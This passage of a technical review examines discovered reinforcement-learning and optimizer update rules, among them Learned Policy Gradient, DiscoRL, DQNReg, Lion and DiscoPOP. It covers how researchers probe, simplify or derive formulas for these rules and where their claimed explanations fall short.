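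Researchers had long treated clipping and KL penalties as separate algorithms, and many experiments compare them. Colletti and Holzinger found that the two versions had indistinguishable training curves on five MuJoCo tasks, as expected if their gradients are identical. Depending on which of the two formulas a search had recovered from a neural network, a reader might have concluded that the network clips its updates or that it penalises divergence, and either description would be right.

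This kind of ambiguity is harmless because the two formulas give the same output for every ratio and advantage. A second kind arises when formulas agree only roughly, or only on the data used for fitting, as with the two formulas that Zheng and colleagues fitted to the same LSTM optimizer. Such formulas can differ on new inputs, and the fit gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The LPO formulas show a third kind, in which the rules differ but the agents do about equally well. Distilled formulas with reversals in unexpected places still matched their teachers' returns, and the hand-fitted formula, which has no such reversals, matched its own teacher's. Perhaps the returns depend little on where a reversal occurs, or few actions reach those ratios during training. Either way, good returns are weak evidence that a particular feature of a formula matters. A retraining experiment like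 the one on LPO's spikes could test the reversal at 1.13 by removing it from the Ant formula, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the agents get worse.

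## Probing large discovered rules that have no formula

For some discovered rules, nobody has found a formula by hand or by search, so researchers study them by experiment. They decode information from a rule's intermediate quantities, switch off parts of the rule, or plot its output under different conditions. These tests can show what a component does for the learner and what the rule depends on. But they don't produce a formula that could train an agent in place of the network, or one whose properties researchers could prove.

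### Learned Policy Gradient and its unnamed predictions

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. LPO does too, since its advantages come from a conventionally trained critic. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) removed the value function and left the outer loop to find a substitute. The resulting update rule is called Learned Policy Gradient.

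For each state, the agent outputs its policy and a prediction vector $y$ of 30 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. The update rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience from last to first. At each step it receives 64 numbers: the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states. Goldie and colleagues list 19 for the version in their comparison. The rule never receives the state or the identity of the action, so it can train agents on tasks with entirely different observations and controls.

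The LSTM returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's parameters change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha_y$ sets the weight of the second term. In the first term, $\hat\pi$ takes the place of the advantage in an ordinary policy gradient. The second term pulls the agent's prediction towards the target, using the KL divergence as the measure of distance.

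At the start of meta-training, the targets for $y$ are arbitrary and have no useful effect on the policy. The predictions become useful only when the rule has both a sensible target for them and a way to use them in $\hat\pi$, and the outer loop has to find both together. Oh and colleagues found meta-training very unstable without several aids, including penalties on large outputs and automatic tuning of the learning rate for each task. A variant given a conventional value function trained stably without the penalties but produced a worse rule.

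Meta-training used 15 toy environments. Most were grid worlds with rewarding and harmful objects, and the rest were chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. On most of these, Learned Policy Gradient trained agents better than A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a value function. The variant with the conventional value function was not clearly better than A2C, so much of the rule's advantage on these tasks seems to come from its freedom to learn its own predictions. The rule also trained agents to superhuman scores on 14 Atari games that were not used in meta-training, though it was weaker than A2C overall.

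### What the predictions contain

To see what the vector $y$ represents, Oh and colleagues fixed a near-optimal policy in a new grid world and let the rule update only $y$. Some of the 30 numbers in $y$ became large around rewarding squares, and the high values spread to neighbouring squares, as they do in a true value function.

In a second, quantitative test, the researchers generated prediction vectors in many grid worlds with a discount factor of 0.995, then trained a small network to calculate the true values from them. On 10 unseen grid worlds, it did almost as well as a network given a conventionally learned value function. It could also recover values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, for which the conventional value function did not contain enough information.

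One number per state is not enough for that. Suppose one state is 2 steps from a reward of 1, and another is 140 steps from a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.995, both states are worth about 0.99. With a factor of 0.9, the first is worth 0.81 and the second practically nothing. A single value of 0.99 can't distinguish the two states, so the learned vector must contain some information about when rewards arrive.

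The predictions also appear to be bootstrapped, which means that the target for one state depends on the agent's own prediction for a later state. In the simplest conventional version, the target for the value of a state is

$$r + \gamma\,v(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $v(s')$ the current estimate for the next state. Repeated updates of this kind carry information about a distant reward backwards, one state at a time.

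Learned Policy Gradient receives the prediction for the next state, so it has the input it needs to use later predictions when computing $\hat y$. Doing so would help because its window is only 20 steps long, while training episodes can last up to 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.995, the next 20 steps carry only $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%, of the total weight that a value function gives to the future. If rewards keep arriving, a prediction that matches the true values at this discount factor has to draw on predictions for later states. This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to alter the prediction for the next state and measure how much $\hat y$ changes.

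Finally, the researchers started the predictions from two different random settings and found that, on average over 128 grid worlds, they converged to almost the same values. Conventional value learning has been proven to converge in small, fully tabulated problems. Learned Policy Gradient has no such proof. Oh and colleagues point out that its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, and the experiment shows only that they didn't in these grid worlds.

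Many different update rules could produce all these results. For example, one method might wait for the end of each episode and average the returns that followed each state, while another bootstraps after every step. Both can converge to the true values in a small grid world, so both would pass the regression and convergence tests, but they have different formulas and learn at different speeds. Decoding also doesn't show that the rule uses all the information in the vector. The values the small network extracts at a discount factor of 0.9 may have no influence on $\hat\pi$.

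### DiscoRL at scale

DiscoRL extends this approach to much larger agents and more demanding games. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the team's *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The researchers meta-trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two suites of unseen games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those suites to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

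An independent test on a much smaller scale gave mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used Disco103 to train small agents on six tasks for 4 million steps each and compared it with DQN, a standard hand-designed method that learns the value of each action. Disco103 averaged higher than DQN on two Atari games, Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and DQN was ahead on the other four tasks. The published Atari evaluation used 200 million steps and large networks that process images, so these results are weak evidence of how Disco103 performs under the conditions for which it was designed.

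Unlike Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL keeps a conventional value function and adds predictions without a set meaning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the parts of Disco103. The agent outputs a policy, a value estimate, 600 numbers for the discovered predictions, and further predictions for each possible action. The update rule contains one recurrent network that processes each stretch of experience and another whose memory persists across updates throughout training.

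Some of this machinery is already in closed form. For example, the program compresses the target for each value estimate with

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001x$$

which turns a value of 1,000 into about 31.6 − 1 + 1 = 31.6.

 

Nobody has a comparable expression for the parts the outer loop learned, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to distil DiscoRL into a formula or a smaller network. DiscoRL has hundreds of inputs and a lasting memory, the two features that made much smaller rules hard to distil.

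### What DiscoRL's predictions respond to

According to Oh and colleagues, the discovered predictions identify important features of upcoming events on moderate timescales, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy. A value function contains no separate information about entropy, since two states can have the same expected return even if the agent always takes the same action in one and acts almost at random in the other. Predicting entropy could therefore give the rule information about where the policy is still unsettled, but the correlation alone doesn't show how the rule uses the prediction.

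Luo notes that the original analysis of the predictions and of bootstrapping used Disco57, but the version other researchers can download is Disco103. The outer loop determines what the predictions mean, so a second round of meta-training could have given them a different meaning.

The predictions may also do different jobs in different tasks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* reports that, when Disco103 trained groups of agents, its discovered predictions were close to maximum entropy. They were spread almost evenly over the categories and so carried little information. Training them nevertheless helped to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few actions. (The paper gives the entropy as 8.485 nats, but a single distribution over 600 categories can't exceed 6.40, so the figure must combine several distributions or use another unit.)

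The effect of removing the predictions also depends on the task. Luo switched off the losses that train them in Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. This barely affected performance on an 8 × 8 grid but greatly reduced it on a 16 × 16 grid. Testing only the small grid might have suggested that a simplified rule could omit the predictions.

### Interventions on DiscoRL's memory

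In the main experiments, Luo kept the rule's weights fixed and changed the memory that persists between updates. Luo reset it to zero after every update, froze it partway through training, or replaced it with the memory from another run. The agent kept learning in every condition.

Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000, which doesn't change which policy is best. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 across the whole range (0 is random play and 1 is optimal). With the memory held at zero, it reached that level only for multipliers of 1 and above. The result at the low end of the range is uncertain, because a second experiment on different hardware gave an average of only 0.68 at a multiplier of 0.001. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the rule worked at all five tested multipliers even without its memory.

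The transplants show that the content of the memory matters. The table gives average scores over 12 runs at a multiplier of 0.001.

| Initial memory | Free to change | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| From a run with the same reward size | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| From a run with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A fixed memory from the wrong reward scale performed far worse than a random one, so the memory evidently carries information related to the size of rewards. When the rule could revise that memory, it recovered much of the lost performance. At a multiplier of 1,000, all these conditions scored about 0.99.

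The memory may do something like dividing rewards by their typical size, in which case an explicit formula could replace it, but the experiments don't settle this. Luo looked for particular directions in the memory that influence learning, but none of the eight comparisons showed a detectable effect. The rule also keeps conventional running averages, and freezing those narrowed the usable range as well, from six powers of ten to four. Luo suggests adding explicit normalisation and checking whether an unsuitable memory still does harm.

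On a larger version of Catch, the final score was 0.97 with a memory that updated throughout training, 0.95 with a memory frozen after 400 of the 20,000 updates, and 0.79 with no memory. Most of the memory's benefit therefore came from what it had accumulated in the first 2% of training. For this task, a set of constants might replace the lasting memory after a short calibration phase, which would remove one obstacle to fitting a formula. The network would still have to produce the constants, and the other recurrent network would remain.

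Luo applied the same test to OPEN on two simplified Atari games. Holding OPEN's memory at zero had a detectable effect in only one of six conditions, and every estimated loss was below 6% of the improvement from training. The memory was a serious problem for distillation, but a student might not have needed to reproduce it on these games.

Interventions can also show that a comparison is misleading. When Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the discovered rule's apparent adaptability came largely from the surrounding program. DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, most of which the reversal had made obsolete. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better.

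### An objective that reverses during training

Jackson and colleagues conditioned a version of LPO on training progress, using a small network with no memory. The network receives LPO's usual eight inputs and the same eight multiplied by $n/N$, the fraction of training completed. All sixteen are zero when the policy has not changed, which preserves the structure that keeps the drift function valid.

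The researchers plotted the slope of the objective at the start, middle and end of training, on the same axes as LPO's original map. At the start, the map has the original's rollback for bad actions and its optimism about good ones. At the end, the pattern is reversed, and the update pushes the probability of a good action back down after a large rise and keeps lowering the probability of bad actions.

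The average slope also changes. It is positive at the start, so the update tends to raise the probability of whichever actions the agent has sampled, which encourages exploration. By the end it is negative, which favours a more decisive policy. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a shift from optimism to pessimism.

No formula in $r$ and $A$ alone can reproduce these maps, because it gives each combination of the two a single slope throughout training. For an action with an advantage of −1 whose probability has halved, the hand-fitted formula of Lu and colleagues gives a slope of 0.34, so the probability rises again. That matches the early map, but late in training the slope there has to be negative. A formula that averaged the two slopes would be wrong both early and late in training.

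A formula with time as a third variable could change sign. The simplest candidate is a blend,

$$f(r,A,t) = (1-t)\,f_{\text{start}}(r,A) + t\,f_{\text{end}}(r,A), \qquad t = n/N$$

If both parts meet the three drift conditions, the blend also meets them at every fixed $t$, and an exact update still can't lower the return. In the example, if the late slope were −1, the blended slope would change sign about a quarter of the way through training. The linear blend is only a hypothesis, since Jackson and colleagues' plots don't establish that the transition is linear. Testing it would require fitting both parts, comparing the blend with the network at many intermediate times, and training agents with the blend.

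### A discovered rule that reduced to REINFORCE

The learned part of one recent rule, DUOS, was almost constant, which made the rule easy to identify. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, meta-trained DUOS for games in which the other player is also learning. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to influence what the opponent learns. DUOS has to do this from its own experience, without access to the opponent's policy or parameters.

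For simple games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule is a recurrent network that can change the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Against a simple learner, the opponent eventually cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the runs with the DUOS agent's final policy fixed from the first match onwards, the opponent cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The opponent's cooperation therefore came from the way the policy changed over time. This is good evidence of opponent shaping, but it doesn't provide a formula for the changes.

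Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, has too many states for that design, so Lee and colleagues used a more restricted rule. It starts from an ordinary policy gradient, which weights each action's gradient by that action's advantage, and multiplies each action's contribution by a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. The network supplies only $\alpha$, which depends only on which coin each player collected last. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the update is exactly REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method.

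After meta-training, the multipliers were always around 1.00, so the constant 1 can replace the network. The network had learned no useful distinction between the situations. Better strategies were available, since DUOS came third of five methods in this game, behind two designed to shape opponents.

Lee and colleagues say the likely cause is the rule's restricted form, since it can only rescale the REINFORCE step. The value of 1.00 is also the largest multiplier permitted. Larger multipliers would have produced larger steps, so meta-training may have been selecting for faster learning rather than for REINFORCE itself. Repeating the experiment with a wider range or a separately tuned learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

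## Searching for formulas directly, without a neural teacher

A researcher who wants a readable update rule can also search for one without a neural network. A program proposes formulas, trains learners with each one and keeps the formulas that train them best. The result is an explicit formula from the start, with no teacher to deviate from. But testing each candidate requires training runs, whereas Zheng and colleagues only had to compare their candidates with recorded outputs.

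### Evolving a loss for value learning

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for losses that train an agent to estimate action values. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN minimizes the squared error $\delta^2$, where

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - Y, \qquad Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s', a')$$

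Here $r$ is the reward, and $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the network that the gradient doesn't change.

Each candidate loss is a graph of up to 20 operations, such as addition, maximum and logarithm, applied to the agent's experience and the outputs of its networks. A mutation replaces one operation with a random one. The search keeps a population of 300 graphs. In each cycle, it draws 25, mutates a copy of the best of them and discards the oldest graph in the population.

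Two checks save computation. The search evaluates each new loss on ten random inputs to see whether it duplicates an earlier one, as about 70% did by the end. A loss that isn't a duplicate must first train an agent to balance a pole (CartPole), a test that eliminated roughly another 40%. One search still took about 72 hours on 300 CPUs for some 20,000 losses, or about one CPU-hour per loss.

Starting from random graphs and using two training tasks, the search found exactly the DQN loss, thereby rediscovering temporal-difference learning, which relies on bootstrapping. With CartPole as the only task, it found the same loss without the discount factor $\gamma$, probably because CartPole is too easy to require one.

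Starting from DQN instead of random graphs improved the final training performance by 40%. One such search produced DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on almost all the simple control and gridworld tasks. It also beat published scores for both methods and for PPO on four Atari games. On Road Runner, it scored 65,516, while the best of the other three scored 44,127. This transfer is impressive because the search had used no games with image inputs, but four games are a small sample and the baseline scores came from other papers.

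Co-Reyes and colleagues interpret the extra term as a regularizer that prevents overestimated values. They measured the estimates and found that DQNReg's settle well below the true values. Completing the square gives a more exact description:

$$\delta^2 + 0.1Q = \left(Q - (Y - 0.05)\right)^2 + 0.1Y - 0.0025$$

The last two terms have no gradient, so DQNReg is exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps left in an episode, the estimate should end up about 3.2 too low.

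This suggests another reason for DQNReg's success. A penalty on each step encourages the agent to finish quickly. It also makes actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which encourages exploration when rewards are rare. DQNReg did particularly well on gridworld tasks where the other methods never earned any reward. This explanation doesn't appear in the paper, even though the formula has only two terms.

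### Lion and the simplification of an evolved program

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a similar search to find the optimizer Lion. Their candidates are short programs that take the parameters, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and return a step and updated memory variables. The search can therefore change how an optimizer keeps information about past gradients, whereas formulas fitted to recurrent optimizers were limited to a window of recent gradients.

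The search started from AdamW. Good programs are rare in this space, and a random search through two million programs found none close to AdamW. Each evolutionary search ran for about 72 hours on 100 of Google's TPU V2 chips and generated 200,000–300,000 programs. Recognizing duplicates reduced the number that had to be run to 20,000–30,000, each taking up to 20 minutes. Repeated searches brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days.

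The training tasks were tiny, and the networks the researchers cared about could take more than 10,000 times as much computation. Programs often kept improving on the tiny tasks while getting worse on larger ones, and this divergence began early in half of 50 searches. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then tested those that passed on tasks 100 times larger.

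The program they selected had 21 statements. Automatic clean-up reduced it to 12, and people reduced those to six.

| Change | Justification |
|---|---|
| Remove statements that don't affect the output | Exact |
| Remove a cosh whose result the next step overwrites | Exact |
| Replace $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ with $\mathrm{sign}(m)$ | Exact |
| Remove clipping and an arcsine applied to the gradient | Quality did not drop |
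| Merge two running averages into one | Approximate, because of rounding |

What remains is Lion:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta\right)$$

$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion stores one number per parameter, whereas Adam stores two.

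The change in the last row of the table is larger than it looks. Merging the averages multiplies the evolved constants, 0.9 and 1.109, to give 0.998, but the researchers rounded 1.109 to 1.1 and got 0.99. A running average with factor $\beta$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, so the rounding cut the memory from more than 500 steps to about 100, although the paper calls the two versions equivalent. For language models, the researchers later shortened the memory to about 50 steps.

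This simplification is a kind of distillation in which the teacher is a program. The researchers accepted a shorter rule because it trained networks well, even where it no longer matched the original.

Lion's advantage depends on the network. On the image benchmark ImageNet, the transformer ViT-B/16 reached 77.44% accuracy when trained with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. The older ResNet-50 reached 76.45% with Lion and 76.34% with AdamW. On the researchers' largest language dataset, models trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with Adafactor, a standard optimizer.

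The researchers also tested whether Lion needs two different averaging factors. On a smaller image transformer, versions with a single factor reached about 78.2% accuracy, below AdamW's 78.89% and Lion's 79.46%. This is good evidence that Lion's unusual handling of momentum matters.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that produced sign-based updates. Like Lion, its optimizer omits Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. However, people chose the building blocks for both searches, so the agreement is less surprising.

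### What Lion optimizes

Lion came without any mathematical guarantee. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved that it solves a problem nobody had asked it to solve:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{for every } i$$

where $f$ is the loss. The update shows where the limit comes from. The sign term has size 1 and the decay term has size $\lambda|\theta_i|$. Once a parameter exceeds $1/\lambda$, the decay is stronger than the sign term and the parameter shrinks, whatever its gradient.

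For example, the loss $(\theta_1 - 1.5)^2 + \theta_2^2$ has its minimum at (1.5, 0). With $\lambda = 0.5$ the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the limit is 0.67, so the best point it can reach is (0.67, 0). The researchers also trained an image classifier with $\lambda = 10$, and all its parameters were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps.

Inside the limits, the loss itself may rise for a while, so it can't serve as proof of progress. The researchers instead found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases during training. For Lion it has the form

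$$H(\theta, m) = f(\theta) + C\sum_i \left(|m_i| + \lambda\theta_i m_i\right)$$

with a constant $C \ge 0$. (The sign of the last term follows the definition of $m$ above, which is opposite to the paper's.) No term in the sum can be negative while $|\theta_i| \le 1/\lambda$. The monotonic decrease holds in the limit of very small steps with exact gradients, and the paper treats finite steps separately.

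According to the theory, the $\lambda = 10$ that Chen, Liang and colleagues recommend for an image transformer confines every parameter to ±0.1. For a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, they used 0.01, which gives a limit of ±100. Few parameters are likely to get near that limit, so the constraint probably has little effect on Lion's performance on that model.

Other researchers have extended the analysis. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a point satisfying the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{d}/K^{1/4}$ for $d$ parameters and $K$ steps. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies the same framework to Muon and shows that it limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Lions and Muons* derives guarantees for both optimizers by treating them as versions of Frank–Wolfe,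 a classical method for constrained problems.

These proofs establish what Lion converges to, but not why it trains some image transformers better than AdamW does.

### Rules that win on small problems

In July 2026, Finkelstein and Brum searched for update rules without starting from a complete optimizer. They searched expression trees with a fixed depth of 5, built from 22 ingredients that included gradients, running averages and constants. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{65}$ such expressions. Each one computes the new weight directly, whereas most searches look for a change to subtract from the old weight.

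In each of the 30 test cases, one of three small networks had to learn one of ten known equations in 10 passes over the data. In 25 cases, the search found a rule that gave a lower error than the best of eight tuned standard optimizers. Four of the five failures involved the largest network.

The paper reports a 44.47% reduction in error over the 25 successful cases. That figure pools errors of very different sizes, and about three-quarters of the reduction comes from one case, where the error fell from 293 million to 2.9 million. The median reduction is about 30%. The researchers did not repeat the experiments with other random seeds.

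The best rules had no single common form, although four patterns occurred in more than one case. The simplest is

$$w_{\text{new}} = C_1\mu + C_2$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the gradient and the constants vary. None of the four patterns contains the old weight. With this rule, any weight whose average gradient reaches zero moves to $C_2$, so the network can't stay at a solution where the gradients vanish unless all its weights are equal. Such a rule may reduce the error quickly in 10 passes, but it can't be a good general optimizer. The formula makes this obvious, whereas the error scores don't show it at all.

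### Language models as a source of proposals

Most mutations in an evolutionary search are useless. A language model can propose formulas that resemble methods known to work, so the search needs fewer candidates. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to propose losses for training language models on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred.

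The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization, minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$, which always falls as $\rho$ rises. Here $\rho$ is the log of the ratio of the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, minus the same quantity for the model before training. GPT-4 wrote losses as code and received their scores as feedback, much as o3-mini later did for drift functions. The researchers evaluated about 100 losses, each by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model and scoring its conversations.

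The loss that scored highest in the search did slightly worse than Direct Preference Optimization on a separate conversation benchmark. The researchers instead highlighted DiscoPOP, which won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 there, against 11.2% for the standard method, with standard errors of about 1 point. They chose it after seeing such results, which makes this less of an independent test. On summarization it was slightly behind the standard method. Its formula is

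$$f = \left(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\right)\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\right) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta = \tau = 0.05$.

Training starts at $\rho = 0$, where this loss slopes upwards, so minimizing it initially makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one. The slope has the wrong sign for every $\rho$ between about −2.4 and 1.4, and a pair of responses could get stuck in a local minimum at the lower end. The researchers noticed the slope and suggest that it might help by introducing a curriculum or randomness, but they did not test this. When they set $\beta$ to 0.01 in a task that called for positive film reviews, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect the local minimum was the cause. Removing the upward-sloping segment and retraining would show whether the segment helps or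 whether DiscoPOP works despite it.

Their claim that the exponential term emphasizes larger differences is also doubtful. The term's slope is $1 + e^{-\beta\rho}$ times that of the standard loss, so it is twice as steep at $\rho = 0$ and almost equally steep when $\rho$ is large.

DiscoPOP's search evaluated every loss directly on a language model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an approach that needs less compute, because it learns the parameters of an objective on simulated robots and then transfers the objective to language models.

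Systems from 2026 propose larger parts of an algorithm. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) introduces POISE, which starts from GRPO, a relative of PPO that calculates advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. POISE evaluated 64 candidate algorithms and found some that considerably improved mathematical reasoning. The evolutionary searches evaluated far more candidates, 20,000 or more, but each POISE evaluation requires training a language model.

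Searches that start from a good algorithm often return a variant of it. To force something new, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* prohibits bootstrapped targets, temporal-difference errors, and separate policy and value learners. A language model writes the whole learning rule as code, while the policy network and the optimizer stay fixed.

*RLDISCOVER*, from October 2026, allows coordinated changes to several components and reserves most of its training budget for promising candidates. In some cases its programs completed tasks that the starting algorithm could not. Separate searches repeatedly found losses that adapt to outliers, value targets that change with training progress, and schedules that use information from earlier in training. These repeated findings are encouraging, but searches that use the same language model are not fully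 independent because they share its tendencies.

*OPTScientist* restricts the language instead. Its agents build optimizers from modules for direction, scaling, memory and so on, and a compiler rejects many invalid combinations before any training. This addresses the problem that many of the proposals for OPEN failed to run.

These searches may be unreliable. FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves programs with a language model, found its best-known mathematical result in only 4 of 140 runs, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026). One successful formula reported in a paper may therefore be weak evidence of what the next run would find.

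### Does anyone understand the code?

Language models usually give a reason along with a formula. The reason may be wrong, as with the MinAtar drift function whose "non-negativity" step removed the penalty for bad actions. It may also sound plausible even though the change helped for some other reason or did not help at all.

OPTScientist includes reasoning in the search. Its agents form a hypothesis, write an optimizer, run it, criticize the result and revise. This is better than adding an explanation afterwards, but a good score supports a hypothesis only if the comparison isolates the proposed cause. If an agent changes the scaling and the schedule together, a lower loss doesn't show which change was responsible.

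Removing one part at a time is more convincing. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) does this for GRPO, a hand-designed method whose PPO-style constraints have a well-known rationale. A version without those constraints beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks, while learning only from good answers caused instability and collapse. The experiment undermines the usual rationale for the constraints but supports the one for also learning from bad answers, and reading the loss could not have settled either question.

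Lion's two averaging factors passed a test of this kind. DiscoPOP's upward-sloping segment hasn't been tested this way, and neither has the idea that DQNReg works by reducing overestimation. All three formulas are short and public, so the missing experiments would be easy to set up.

### Is it worth training a network first?

The usual objection to direct search is its cost, but meta-learning a network can take just as many training runs.

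| Search | Starting point | Candidates or training runs |
|---|---|---|
| LPO (neural network) | PPO | About 21,500 runs |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | DQN or random graphs | About 20,000 losses |
| Lion | AdamW | 20,000–30,000 programs per search |
| DiscoPOP | Existing preference losses | About 100 losses |
| POISE | GRPO | 64 algorithms |

However, the runs do not all need the same amount of compute. Goldie and colleagues left direct evolutionary search out of their comparison partly because reinforcement learning needs compute-heavy simulations. They also point out that copies of a neural rule with different weights all perform the same operations, so a GPU can run many of them at once. Evolved programs perform different operations, so they are much harder to run in parallel.

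A small adjustment to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, and an outer loop can combine many such adjustments, whereas replacing one operation in a formula often breaks it. Where meta-gradients are practical, they also show which way to change each weight. Networks can take in many inputs, as OPEN does, without anyone deciding which ones matter.

Those benefits only help someone who wants a formula if the formula keeps them. LPO's formula did, but in OPEN's case the search for a formula lost practically everything the network had learned. Direct search avoids this loss because it selects formulas by how well they train learners. It can also give a formula its own memory, as in Lion. But it may overfit to the small tasks used to limit the compute it needs, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that optimizers found this way need careful validation across model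 sizes.

Training a network first therefore makes most sense for rules with few inputs, such as LPO. With many inputs, the network may be the only rule that uses them well, but current methods can't turn it into a formula. Language-model proposals did better than distillation on most new tasks in Goldie and colleagues' study, but the study doesn't show whether evolutionary search would have done even better. To find out, researchers would need to give both approaches the same inputs, starting rule and computing budget, then test the resulting formulas on tasks that neither had used.
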